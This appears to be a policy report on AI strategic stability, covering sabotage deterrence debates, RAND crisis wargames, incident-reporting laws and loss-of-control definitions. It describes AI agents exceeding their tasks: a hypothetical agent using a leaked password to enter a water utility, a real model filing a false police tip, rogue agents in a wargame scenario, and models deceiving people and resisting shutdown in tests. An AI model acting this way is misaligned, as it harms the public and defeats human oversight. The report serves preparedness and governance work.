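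Inspections would help, and MAIM's defenders suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to enforce a line that it cannot yet monitor. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. This would open the decision window sooner, but it would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI. Hendrycks and Khoja also accept that earlier lines might be necessary, if inspections come first.

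### What past sabotage achieved

Defenders and critics of MAIM both cite Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators normal readings. It is a good precedent for the lower half of the escalation ladder because it caused damage without starting a war. But MIRI reports that it probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium.

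Stuxnet also worked partly because the Iranians did not know what was happening. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter even if the victim cannot establish who did it, and that a state can use early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. These aims conflict when the sabotage is covert, because a company that thinks a software bug caused its training run to fail will fix the bug and carry on.

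In June 2025, American and Israeli aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites. That September, Hendrycks and Khoja called American action against the programme an analogy for MAIM. Five months after they wrote, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. The war had other causes, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter it, but the case can no longer serve as evidence that sabotage keeps a conflict small.

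Earlier attacks on weapons programmes mostly just delayed them, if they had any effect. Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at the Vemork plant in February 1943 to cut off Germany's supply of heavy water for nuclear research. The plant was producing again within months, so American aircraft bombed it, and saboteurs later sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water. Germany turned out to be far from building a bomb. After Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger and more secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

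AI may be even harder to set back covertly. MIRI points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Different organisations run different kinds of hardware, and an operator can cut the power before malware spreads through all of it. A missile would do more lasting damage to a data centre than covert sabotage, though the company could move its work elsewhere.

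A delay might still benefit the saboteur, as it does in the two-period model, but it may not hurt the rival enough to make it give up. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in a 2025 commentary that a state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. If success would be worth ten times the cost of the project, the attempt is worthwhile unless sabotage ruins it at least 90% of the time.

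Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project down, and that the threat could steer the state away from the riskiest methods, such as a recursion. This is plausible, and more modest than claiming that no state would dare to make a bid.

### When sabotage could start a war

The later stages of escalation are frightening enough to deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review left open the option of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war. The United States might also assume that a Chinese threat was a bluff.

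In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but neither country has nuclear weapons, and a war had already begun. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. If that is right, a threat to bomb those targets is not believable as a limited threat. Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller also feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's progress so anxiously that a mistake becomes likely.

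Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that states would fear each other's projects anyway, and that an escalation ladder everyone understands is better than improvised attacks. They are right about the fear, but their defense of the doctrine is less convincing, because a government that has publicly promised to attack at a certain point damages its reputation if it holds back, even when the evidence is doubtful.

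Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, rate the risk of war as high in a world of mutual sabotage, but the risk of losing control of AI as lower than in a race. They think such a world stays stable only if states can see each other's projects clearly and sabotage them easily. Security would have to keep terrorists from getting the models while still letting rival governments in, yet both groups would probably attack the same computers and often differ only in funding.

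### Whether leaders would have to believe it first

A threat to sabotage superintelligence deters only those who think somebody might build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it. Wildeford and Delaney point to a strong status quo bias that makes training an AI model seem like normal business and bombing a data centre seem like an outrage.

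Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies need little persuading to spy on a rival's technology or prepare attacks on its computers, and both writers expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger. Preparing an attack is routine, but a leader would have to be convinced of the danger to order one that might start a war. Mazarr finds little sign of such conviction on either side so far. American officials assume they are ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest with no decisive defeat approaching.

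That may be changing in Washington. In 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security, urged the US government to study whether espionage, cyberattacks or military strikes could stop China from reaching AGI first. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. Officials who understand how powerful AI might become could prepare for it properly, but they might also become more willing to attack. In the two-period model, these officials would lower their estimate of p′.

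### Vulnerable or well protected

The sharpest practical disagreement is over whether states should protect their AI projects. MAIM depends on the projects staying vulnerable. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody could hope to destroy it, while promising not to attack China's. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over racing or restricting AI. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps over a long period, so that no single moment would bring decisive defeat. If so, each expected fall in p′ is small and the pressure to attack stays low. But if a recursion could produce a large gap within months, a rival would fear a project it could not disrupt.

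Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough, given how little the two countries trust each other. Dispersing and hardening data centres carries its own risk. While a state is doing this work, its rival can expect sabotage to become harder each month, so the rival has the same reason to act early as any state that is losing ground.

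## What officials chose in simulated AI crises

Whether a government speeds up, sabotages its rival or offers a deal in an AI crisis depends partly on what senior officials advise. RAND has simulated these discussions many times in its "Day After AGI" exercises, part of the Infinite Potential series. Usually, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet members and agency heads who advise the US president on security.

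*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format of RAND's exercise. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players discuss options prepared by an imaginary staff and recommend a course to the president. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and the players repeat the process. An exercise takes two hours and players need no preparation, so RAND can run it with many groups.

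By October 2025 RAND had run 52 exercises across nine scenarios. Girven, one of the researchers, reported a total of more than 1,400 player-hours, which works out at about 13 players per run. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has since put the number of simulations in the hundreds.

Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly in response to crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with in advance. So they use the exercises to find out what officials would need in a crisis. Notetakers record which questions the players try to answer, which capabilities they lack and which plans they wish somebody had written.

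### A rival with twelve months to go

In Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that the players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Their estimates depended in turn on what they meant by AGI. Someone who thinks of AGI as a decisive weapon may take the company's announcement to mean the race is over, while someone who thinks of it as a very good model that the economy will take years to absorb can wait for a second opinion.

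Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Bypassing them would save time on consultation but also exclude the people most likely to question the company's claim. The company had a reason to exaggerate because it was asking for help. The players recognized that they needed to judge such technical claims, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a first-mover advantage was real.

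Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulations, and they considered giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed most about China. Those who worried more about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hold back Chinese AI, and they were more willing to consider steps that could make a crisis between the two countries less stable. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

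Players in another scenario, Cyber Surprise, faced a Chinese lead and also favoured an aggressive response. The theory of preventive attack predicts roughly this response from a state that expects to fall behind. But China's actions were scripted in these exercises, so no player responded to the American moves on China's behalf.

Teams do respond to each other in Intelligence Rising, an older game in which players act as governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years, almost 200 hours of play. It found that AI races destabilised the simulated world, that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that the interests of companies and their governments were hard to align.

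A game of four or five hours gives players time to suffer the consequences of their earlier choices, while RAND's two-turn game gives them little. But these lessons are the facilitators' impressions, and some of them helped design the game. If its rules make racing dangerous, races in it will usually go badly.

### An attack from nobody in particular

Robot Insurgency begins with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the government learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, are spreading through the world's computer networks, and have begun to take over factories. Their motives are unknown.

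In all four runs, players spent much of the first turn on who had done it, because each suspect called for a different response.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
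| Rogue AI agents | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread | Necessary partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking China to help contain an AI. A wrong guess would therefore waste time and damage the relationship it needed for the right response.

Waiting for better evidence is worthwhile if the delay does less harm than acting on a best guess would do on average. Suppose officials think there is a 60% chance that China is responsible and a 40% chance that a rogue AI is, and that the wrong response would do 100 units of harm. Acting on their best guess would do 40 units of harm on average, so waiting until they are certain is better if the delay does less than 40. If they are already 90% sure, waiting is better only if the delay does less than 10.

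The players looked for ways to make waiting less risky, although they did not describe it that way. They listed "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of military communications. But they also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards a more aggressive response.

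Participants in a simulated crisis with Russia also disagreed about whether to wait. In an account republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), one member of a mock Principals Committee wanted to "jump the gun", while others thought they could do little until they knew who was responsible. They worried that a long wait would fail to deter Moscow, but also that allies would not support using force on uncertain evidence.

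The same account describes a Chinese scenario in which players asked fewer questions about who was responsible, apparently because China was also moving against Taiwan. Inferring China's responsibility from such moves is usually reasonable, but it would lead officials to wrongly blame China if a rogue AI or a third country attacked during a crisis over Taiwan.

Attackers can also try to use up the defender's time. On 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees played Washington in a Taiwan crisis against an AI agent that played Beijing. The agent's designers had trained it on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. It later attacked cargo-scheduling software, including the data officials would use to make decisions.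 CSIS measures the agent's success more by how long it delayed the American mobilisation than by permanent damage.

The lawmakers had to decide which networks to defend first and whether moving American forces would deter China or escalate the crisis, according to Defense One (2026). They spread their defences widely, and the agent kept finding gaps. The rules made this likely, because each side distributed tokens over ten targets, a lead of three tokens was enough to win a target, and the agent moved after seeing the American defence. If each side had 20 tokens and the Americans put two on every target, the agent could win four targets by putting five on each.

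CSIS concludes that Congress should test its bills against such agents and work with think tanks like CSIS to do it. The first part is a reasonable idea, although beating a thin defence under these rules doesn't show that the agent thinks like Beijing. (The AI models that played national leaders in earlier wargames are a warning about assuming that.)

### A pandemic and mass unemployment

Viral Uplift is a game about the misuse of AI in biology. In it, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND ran the game ten times with 119 players, including senior officials and specialists.

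Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report that players disagreed about whether AI fundamentally changes the biological threat or only makes existing attackers more capable. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them, and about how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. They were unsure at what point an adversary's biological programme should trigger a response.

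The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This would open the decision window sooner. It would also help against natural diseases, which makes it easier to justify than most of what players asked for in these exercises. The virus had already escaped in their scenario, so it is unsurprising that they wished they had found it earlier.

RAND has also run games about the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 runs of two scenarios, Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society, between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly every game, players from government, business and civil society warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers so quickly that existing safety nets would fail. According to the report, the disruption could outpace every tool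 the government now has.

That may be too pessimistic. When the coronavirus pandemic closed much of the American economy in March 2020, Congress passed an enormous relief package within weeks. Getting the money to people took longer, because many state unemployment offices could not handle the number of claims. A temporary closure is also easier to insure against than the permanent loss of an occupation, so the players' concern is still partly justified.

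### When the dangerous model is your own

In exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using an imaginary AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' own government had publicly backed and funded the company that made it.

Restricting FlowGPT would have meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a company the country regarded as a strategic asset. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how officials also depended on that company for information about the danger. They had no reliable way to test the model themselves, and the developer had a reason to understate the risks.

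In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The government had been able to put pressure on FlowGPT's maker, but that no longer helped much, and a cabinet that had spent the first turn working out how to restrict FlowGPT had to start again. This turn is probably the most useful part of the scenario, because it shows how a response can become outdated while officials are still discussing it.

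The officials also spent time debating whether they were in a crisis when they could have been responding. Cyberattacks happen every day, and nobody had settled how many attacks, or how fast a pace, would turn an operational problem into a national emergency. In the five-step sequence, they had detected the danger but were stuck on interpreting it.

They also disagreed about whether to share intelligence on the attacks only within small, trusted groups or more widely, including with potential adversaries. The American players in Robot Insurgency faced a similar problem once they knew the attacker was an AI, and in all four runs they said they would need to cooperate with China.

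### Powers that nobody was sure of

Players in Robot Insurgency wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the US government could do it. They asked which systems were most at risk, which could be turned off separately and what would happen to the people who relied on them. They wanted a list of which infrastructure to disconnect first, and they started from the government's standard list of critical sectors because they had nothing better.

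Companies own most of these machines, and some of the robots might come from abroad, so a shutdown would need help from both the owners and foreign manufacturers. Some players proposed building physical switches into the machines, because an AI that controlled the software could ignore an order to stop. Players in two runs raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that lets the government turn off millions of devices would attract hackers, and a future government could be tempted to misuse it.

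The players were even less sure how to fight the AI itself. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second turn. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others objected that people might wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

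The FlowGPT officials had clearer authority over a company in their own country but lacked the technical knowledge to use it confidently. They suggested using public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information from developers. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) argues that governments alone are unlikely to manage AI's risks in time, partly because private companies do most of the advanced research. It draws on interviews and five RAND exercises to examine how businesses and civil society could fill some of the gaps.

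Companies might be able to help quickly, since the engineers who built a model know it best. But a government that relies on a company's help needs some way to check what the company tells it. The company in Two Moonshots wanted support and the one behind FlowGPT wanted to avoid restrictions, so neither was a neutral adviser.

### What players wished they had prepared

Many of the players' requests were for work that somebody could do in an ordinary week. The European officials wanted a review of how exposed their power grids and government networks were to AI-enabled attacks, because without one they could not decide what to protect first. They also wanted thresholds for declaring an emergency. The American players wanted a detailed response plan that would say how to find compromised systems, track them and shut them down. (Plans of this kind have problems of their own, especially when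 the crisis doesn't match the plan.)

Both groups wanted experts who could examine an AI model quickly. For the Americans, this included working out who had made an AI agent and whether an attack was deliberate or accidental. They were unsure whether the government should hire the experts or borrow them from AI companies.

Players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency also wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI, set up in advance so that both sides would already understand the danger. The European players found international negotiations too slow during the crisis and wanted arrangements that could start quickly. In one American run, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications by the second turn, so a channel over ordinary networks might fail.

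The American and European players asked for similar things, but both exercises used RAND's Day After method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In spring 2025, the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister, and the think tank CIGI held a separate full-day scenario exercise for Canadian officials. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* presents its findings as preliminary and likewise urges governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately.

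### How much the exercises can prove

The exercises are much better at finding gaps than at predicting decisions, and Girven describes their purpose as preparedness rather than prediction. A single run can show that experienced players don't know who could order a shutdown of delivery robots. Someone still has to check the law, because the power may exist without the players knowing about it.

Predicting officials' choices would require larger samples. All four groups in Robot Insurgency wanted a back channel to China, but this would happen about 6% of the time even if only half of all possible groups wanted one. The groups also weren't random samples. RAND invited policymakers who had already shown an interest in AI, and found some players through recommendations from earlier invitees and its own AI policy experts.

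Only 17 of the 50 people who took part in Robot Insurgency's four runs were current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials were in the fourth run, and junior analysts filled nine of the 12 seats in the third. A mixed group is useful for collecting ideas, but its choices are weaker evidence of what a real Principals Committee would choose. The European exercises are better in this respect because senior officials filled every seat.

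The script also determines much of what players worry about. RAND deliberately emphasised loss of control in Robot Insurgency, so players asked for weapons against rogue AI and rules for using them. They might have spent the same money differently if they had compared that danger with an ordinary cyberattack or a pandemic. Two Moonshots assumes that China has a crash programme for AGI, but public evidence has not shown that one exists.

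Players cannot find out whether their advice was good. In Robot Insurgency, the AI spreads no matter what they recommend in the first turn, and the government identifies it after exactly a week. A real government might still be arguing about the evidence a month later, and a wrong choice in the first week could start a war before the second meeting.

The time pressure is not very realistic. Players have two hours for two meetings set a week apart, and they have not gone three days without sleep, as officials in a real crisis might. They also know that nobody has really died in Los Angeles and that they will not have to defend their advice to Congress. The exercises don't show whether real deaths and accountability would make officials more cautious, or whether public demands for action would make them more aggressive.

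RAND's notetakers recorded needs that players stated or that the discussion implied, and RAND analysts then chose the most important. Some of the wish list is therefore the analysts' interpretation. The researchers also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs of Robot Insurgency. The changes were a sensible way to improve the discussion, but they make the four runs harder to compare.

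Smith and colleagues planned further runs in which players might be able to identify an attacker quickly or receive a ready-made plan to criticise. These runs would be more informative if RAND randomly assigned groups to play with or without this help and recorded what each group recommended. If groups that could identify the attacker within hours still chose to mobilise against China, better attribution would be less useful than the players thought.

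## How soon a government would know about an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, through misuse, malfunction or loss of control. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the imaginary government needed a week to identify its attacker. A real government might find out sooner, much later or never. The first evidence of an incident will often be in a private company's records, and several people have to notice it, assess it and pass it on before a national leader hears about it.

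### From a server log to the president

Suppose that on a Friday evening a company's AI agent, told to fix a slow database, finds a leaked password and uses it to enter the control network of a water utility. The company may have software that flags odd behaviour, and the utility's operators may notice a pump they did not start, but both could easily miss the intrusion. In a Deloitte survey cited in a RAND paper on AI adoption, only one in five firms that were already expanding their use of AI said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. If the agent runs on a model that anyone can download, the model's developer cannot see what the agent does.

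An engineer then has to decide whether the alert matters. Most alerts are harmless, so the engineer may leave this one until Monday. The company's safety team has to find out whether the agent acted by itself or on somebody's orders, and its lawyers have to decide whether the event meets the legal definition of an incident. They all have some reason to hope it doesn't, since a report could lead to an investigation and bad publicity.

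In California, an AI incident report goes to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file a report. Somebody at the office must read it and recognize that it is urgent. The office may then send it to the federal government, but the law does not require this, and officials must first consider the risks to trade secrets and national security. A federal agency would then have to work out what the report meant, and somebody on the National Security Council staff would have to decide to tell the president.

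If the alert waits 60 hours for Monday morning, the company investigates for three days, the lawyers take two, and the state and federal officials take a day each, the president hears about the break-in after nine and a half days. That delay would not miss any deadline under California law unless somebody saw an imminent danger to life.

If a company's model blacked out a city, the company would presumably call Washington within the hour. Reports of ambiguous events take longer to arrive, although early notice is most useful while an event is still ambiguous. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, point out that private companies control most of the data on AI failures. They want governments to give their AI safety and security institutes formal mandates for a crisis, beyond advising and monitoring. The Center for a New American Security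 (CNAS, 2025) made a similar case for the federal government, finding that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan left open questions about who has the authority to respond.

### The legal deadlines

American states, the European Union and China have all set deadlines for reporting incidents. The American deadlines below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting section of the state's RAISE Act. The European deadlines come from Article 55 of the AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The Chinese deadlines come from Mayer Brown's *China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures come into effect* (2025) and DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4-hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents*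 (2025).

| Rule | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
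| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| China | "Relatively major" or worse cybersecurity incident at critical infrastructure | 1 hour |
| | The same at a central government body | 2 hours |
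| | The same at any other network operator | 4 hours |

California allows 15 days for a routine incident report, two days longer than the Cuban missile crisis lasted. At its median pace in the UK institute's test, GPT-6.2 Astra could take over four simulated company networks in a row within New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, and three within the EU code's shortest deadline.

The Chinese deadlines are far shorter, and they also bind the officials who pass reports up the hierarchy. For the two gravest classes of incident, the department that receives a report about critical infrastructure has 30 minutes to pass it to the national authorities, and a provincial office has an hour. The national authorities should therefore know within an hour and a half in the first case and five hours in the second. However, these are cybersecurity rules, which cover anyone who builds or runs networks in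 China or provides services through them, according to the translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. They cover software faults as well as attacks, so an AI agent that crashed a power company's network would fall under them, but a model that deceived its developers in a laboratory probably would not.

A report written in the first hour will contain little information, and some of it will be wrong. That is acceptable if its recipients treat it as a reason to find out more, but an official who would treat it as grounds for retaliation would be better off not receiving it.

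American law also leaves out events that matter in a race between states. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a frontier model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the strongest American model and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to report it under SB 53, although the theft might wipe out the American lead overnight. The EU code would require a report within five days. Loss of control likewise counts in California only if it kills or injures somebody or causes a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law does usefully require developers to report some deception by a model even if nobody is harmed. The model must have deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially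 higher risk of catastrophe.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a much broader reporting requirement. Each developer would have to make a formal case that its AI does not endanger national security, and notify the government within 24 hours of any event that weakens a claim in that case. Officials would hear about the stolen model, but also about many trivial events. California has yet to decide how it will sort the reports it already requires, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53.

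Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The smallest company the article describes as covered has annual revenue of $500 million, so the maximum first fine would be 0.2% of its revenue. Congress may also override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would do so for three years, put forward in June by two members of Congress, one from each party. If Congress overrode the state laws without setting its own reporting duty, the American rows of the table would no longer apply.

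### A false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip took about two months to detect and report, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Anthropic disclosed in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on a number of real websites, some run by American government agencies.

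The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam. A more convincing tip might have sent detectives to an innocent person's home.

Even so, the conditions for catching it were about as good as they could be. Anthropic was running its own model, so it did not depend on a customer to notice the problem or keep records. The police had the tip from the start but presumably could not tell that a machine had written it. None of the laws in the table would have required a report, since nobody was hurt and no network failed.

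Shorter deadlines would not have helped much, because they start only when someone discovers the incident. If a company takes 50 days to notice an incident, the government could find out as late as day 65 under California's deadline, day 53 under New York's and day 50 under a four-hour deadline. Halving the detection time would save 25 days, more than any change to the deadline could. New York's law does at least stop a company from gaining time by putting off a decision about whether an incident has occurred, since the 72 hours also start when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

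One harmless tip can't establish how long a dangerous incident would go unnoticed. If a model shut down a hospital, the victims would complain within minutes. The Philadelphia delay is a better guide to quiet events, such as an agent copying passwords it does not yet use. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which should prevent such events during testing but does not speed up detection elsewhere.

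### Malfunction, crime or attack

Attribution means establishing who or what caused an event, and whether it was deliberate. In the invented break-in, the utility sees somebody use a valid password and send commands at machine speed from a rented server. It would see the same if the agent had malfunctioned, if a criminal had hijacked a customer's account to demand a ransom, or if a foreign intelligence service were rehearsing for a war. Other organizations hold the evidence that would distinguish these cases. The AI company has the agent's instructions, a bank knows who paid for the account, and an intelligence agency may have overheard somebody planning the operation.

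An AI agent's instructions may not be enough to identify who was behind an incident, because the agent can pick up hidden commands from a web page it reads, and whoever wrote them may not have an account with the company that runs the model. If the attacker has downloaded or stolen the model and runs it on private computers, no company will have a record of the instructions.

Governments have usually taken months to name the culprit in a major cyberattack.

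| Attack | Came to light | Government named a culprit | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, a film studio | 24 November 2014 | 19 December 2014 (North Korea) | 25 |
| Viasat, a satellite network used in Ukraine | 24 February 2022 | 10 May 2022 (Russia) | 75 |
| SolarWinds, software used by US agencies | 13 December 2020 | 15 April 2021 (Russia) | 123 |
| WannaCry, ransomware that hit British hospitals | 12 May 2017 | 19 December 2017 (North Korea) | 221 |
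| NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018 (Russia) | 233 |

These dates overstate how long governments went without knowing who was responsible, because officials also take time to persuade allies and decide whether to go public. The Washington Post reported in June 2017, about a month after WannaCry, that the US National Security Agency had linked it to North Korea. American agencies said after 23 days that the SolarWinds operation was likely Russian. Even a month is more than twice as long as the Cuban missile crisis. Attackers can also plant false evidence. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics, later identified as Russian, had written code that pointed to North Korea.

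AI companies can sometimes find out faster, because they can read what the attacker typed. Anthropic said in November 2025 that in mid-September it had detected an espionage campaign run through Claude, and that it had spent the next ten days working out the campaign's extent while banning accounts and notifying victims. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Ten days is quick compared with the cases in the table, but it would be too slow in a crisis where officials needed to know whether to mobilise against China or ask for its help.

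### What counts as loss of control

Officials who know that an AI acted by itself may still disagree about how serious the incident is. Loss of control broadly means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, compared many definitions of the term and found no agreement on how capable the AI must be or whether people can regain control afterwards.

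The Philadelphia tip shows how much definitions of loss of control differ. It would probably count under a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, in which it is enough for a system to operate beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. It would not count under the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. The International AI Safety Report also requires this, but the EU code does not require the loss to be irreversible.

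Stix and her co-authors propose three degrees instead of one definition.

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

They rated twelve scenarios from the literature for severity and persistence, using economic damage as a proxy for both. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control follows the economic threshold the US government uses for national-level events. The false tip is plainly a deviation.

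The scheme sorts finished events well but is harder to use in the first hours of a crisis. Persistence is how difficult the harm is to stop, and nobody knows that until they have tried. Changing a password might immediately remove the agent from the water utility, or the agent might already have copied itself to forty other networks.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* avoids this difficulty by grading warning signs instead of damage. Its five levels start at 0, which means nobody has observed any indicators. At level 1, indicators have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Researchers have repeatedly caught models deceiving people and resisting shutdown in tests, so we are probably already at level 2. A government can use this scale to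 see danger growing over the years, but a level that has applied for months is no reason to call an emergency meeting.

### What RAND proposed and what became law

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues recommended ways for governments and developers to prepare for such incidents. To improve detection, they called for a shared definition of loss of control, agreed criteria for recognising it, standard tests, and more information sharing, including about who holds large amounts of computing power. They warned that existing tests might mislead because a model may behave differently in use. They wanted developers to write and rehearse escalation protocols for getting warnings to government. They also asked governments to consider mandatory reporting and to protect employees who speak up.

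Mandatory reporting has made the most progress. Europe and California require it, New York will from January, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois among the states that have passed incident-reporting laws. But the duty falls on developers. California's SB 53 does not require a bank to report that its AI agent has gone wrong, or even to tell the company that built the model.

California has also adopted much of the proposal on employees. A developer may not punish certain staff for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must give those staff an anonymous way to report inside the company. When managers are slow to act, an employee's report could be the fastest way for a government to find out, since the employee can contact the state's attorney general or a federal authority directly.

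California's SB 53 partly addresses escalation protocols. It requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to follow what they publish. But each developer writes its own plan, so RAND's criticism that company frameworks take no consistent approach to escalation still holds. The law also does not require developers to rehearse their plans. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for warnings between their governments.

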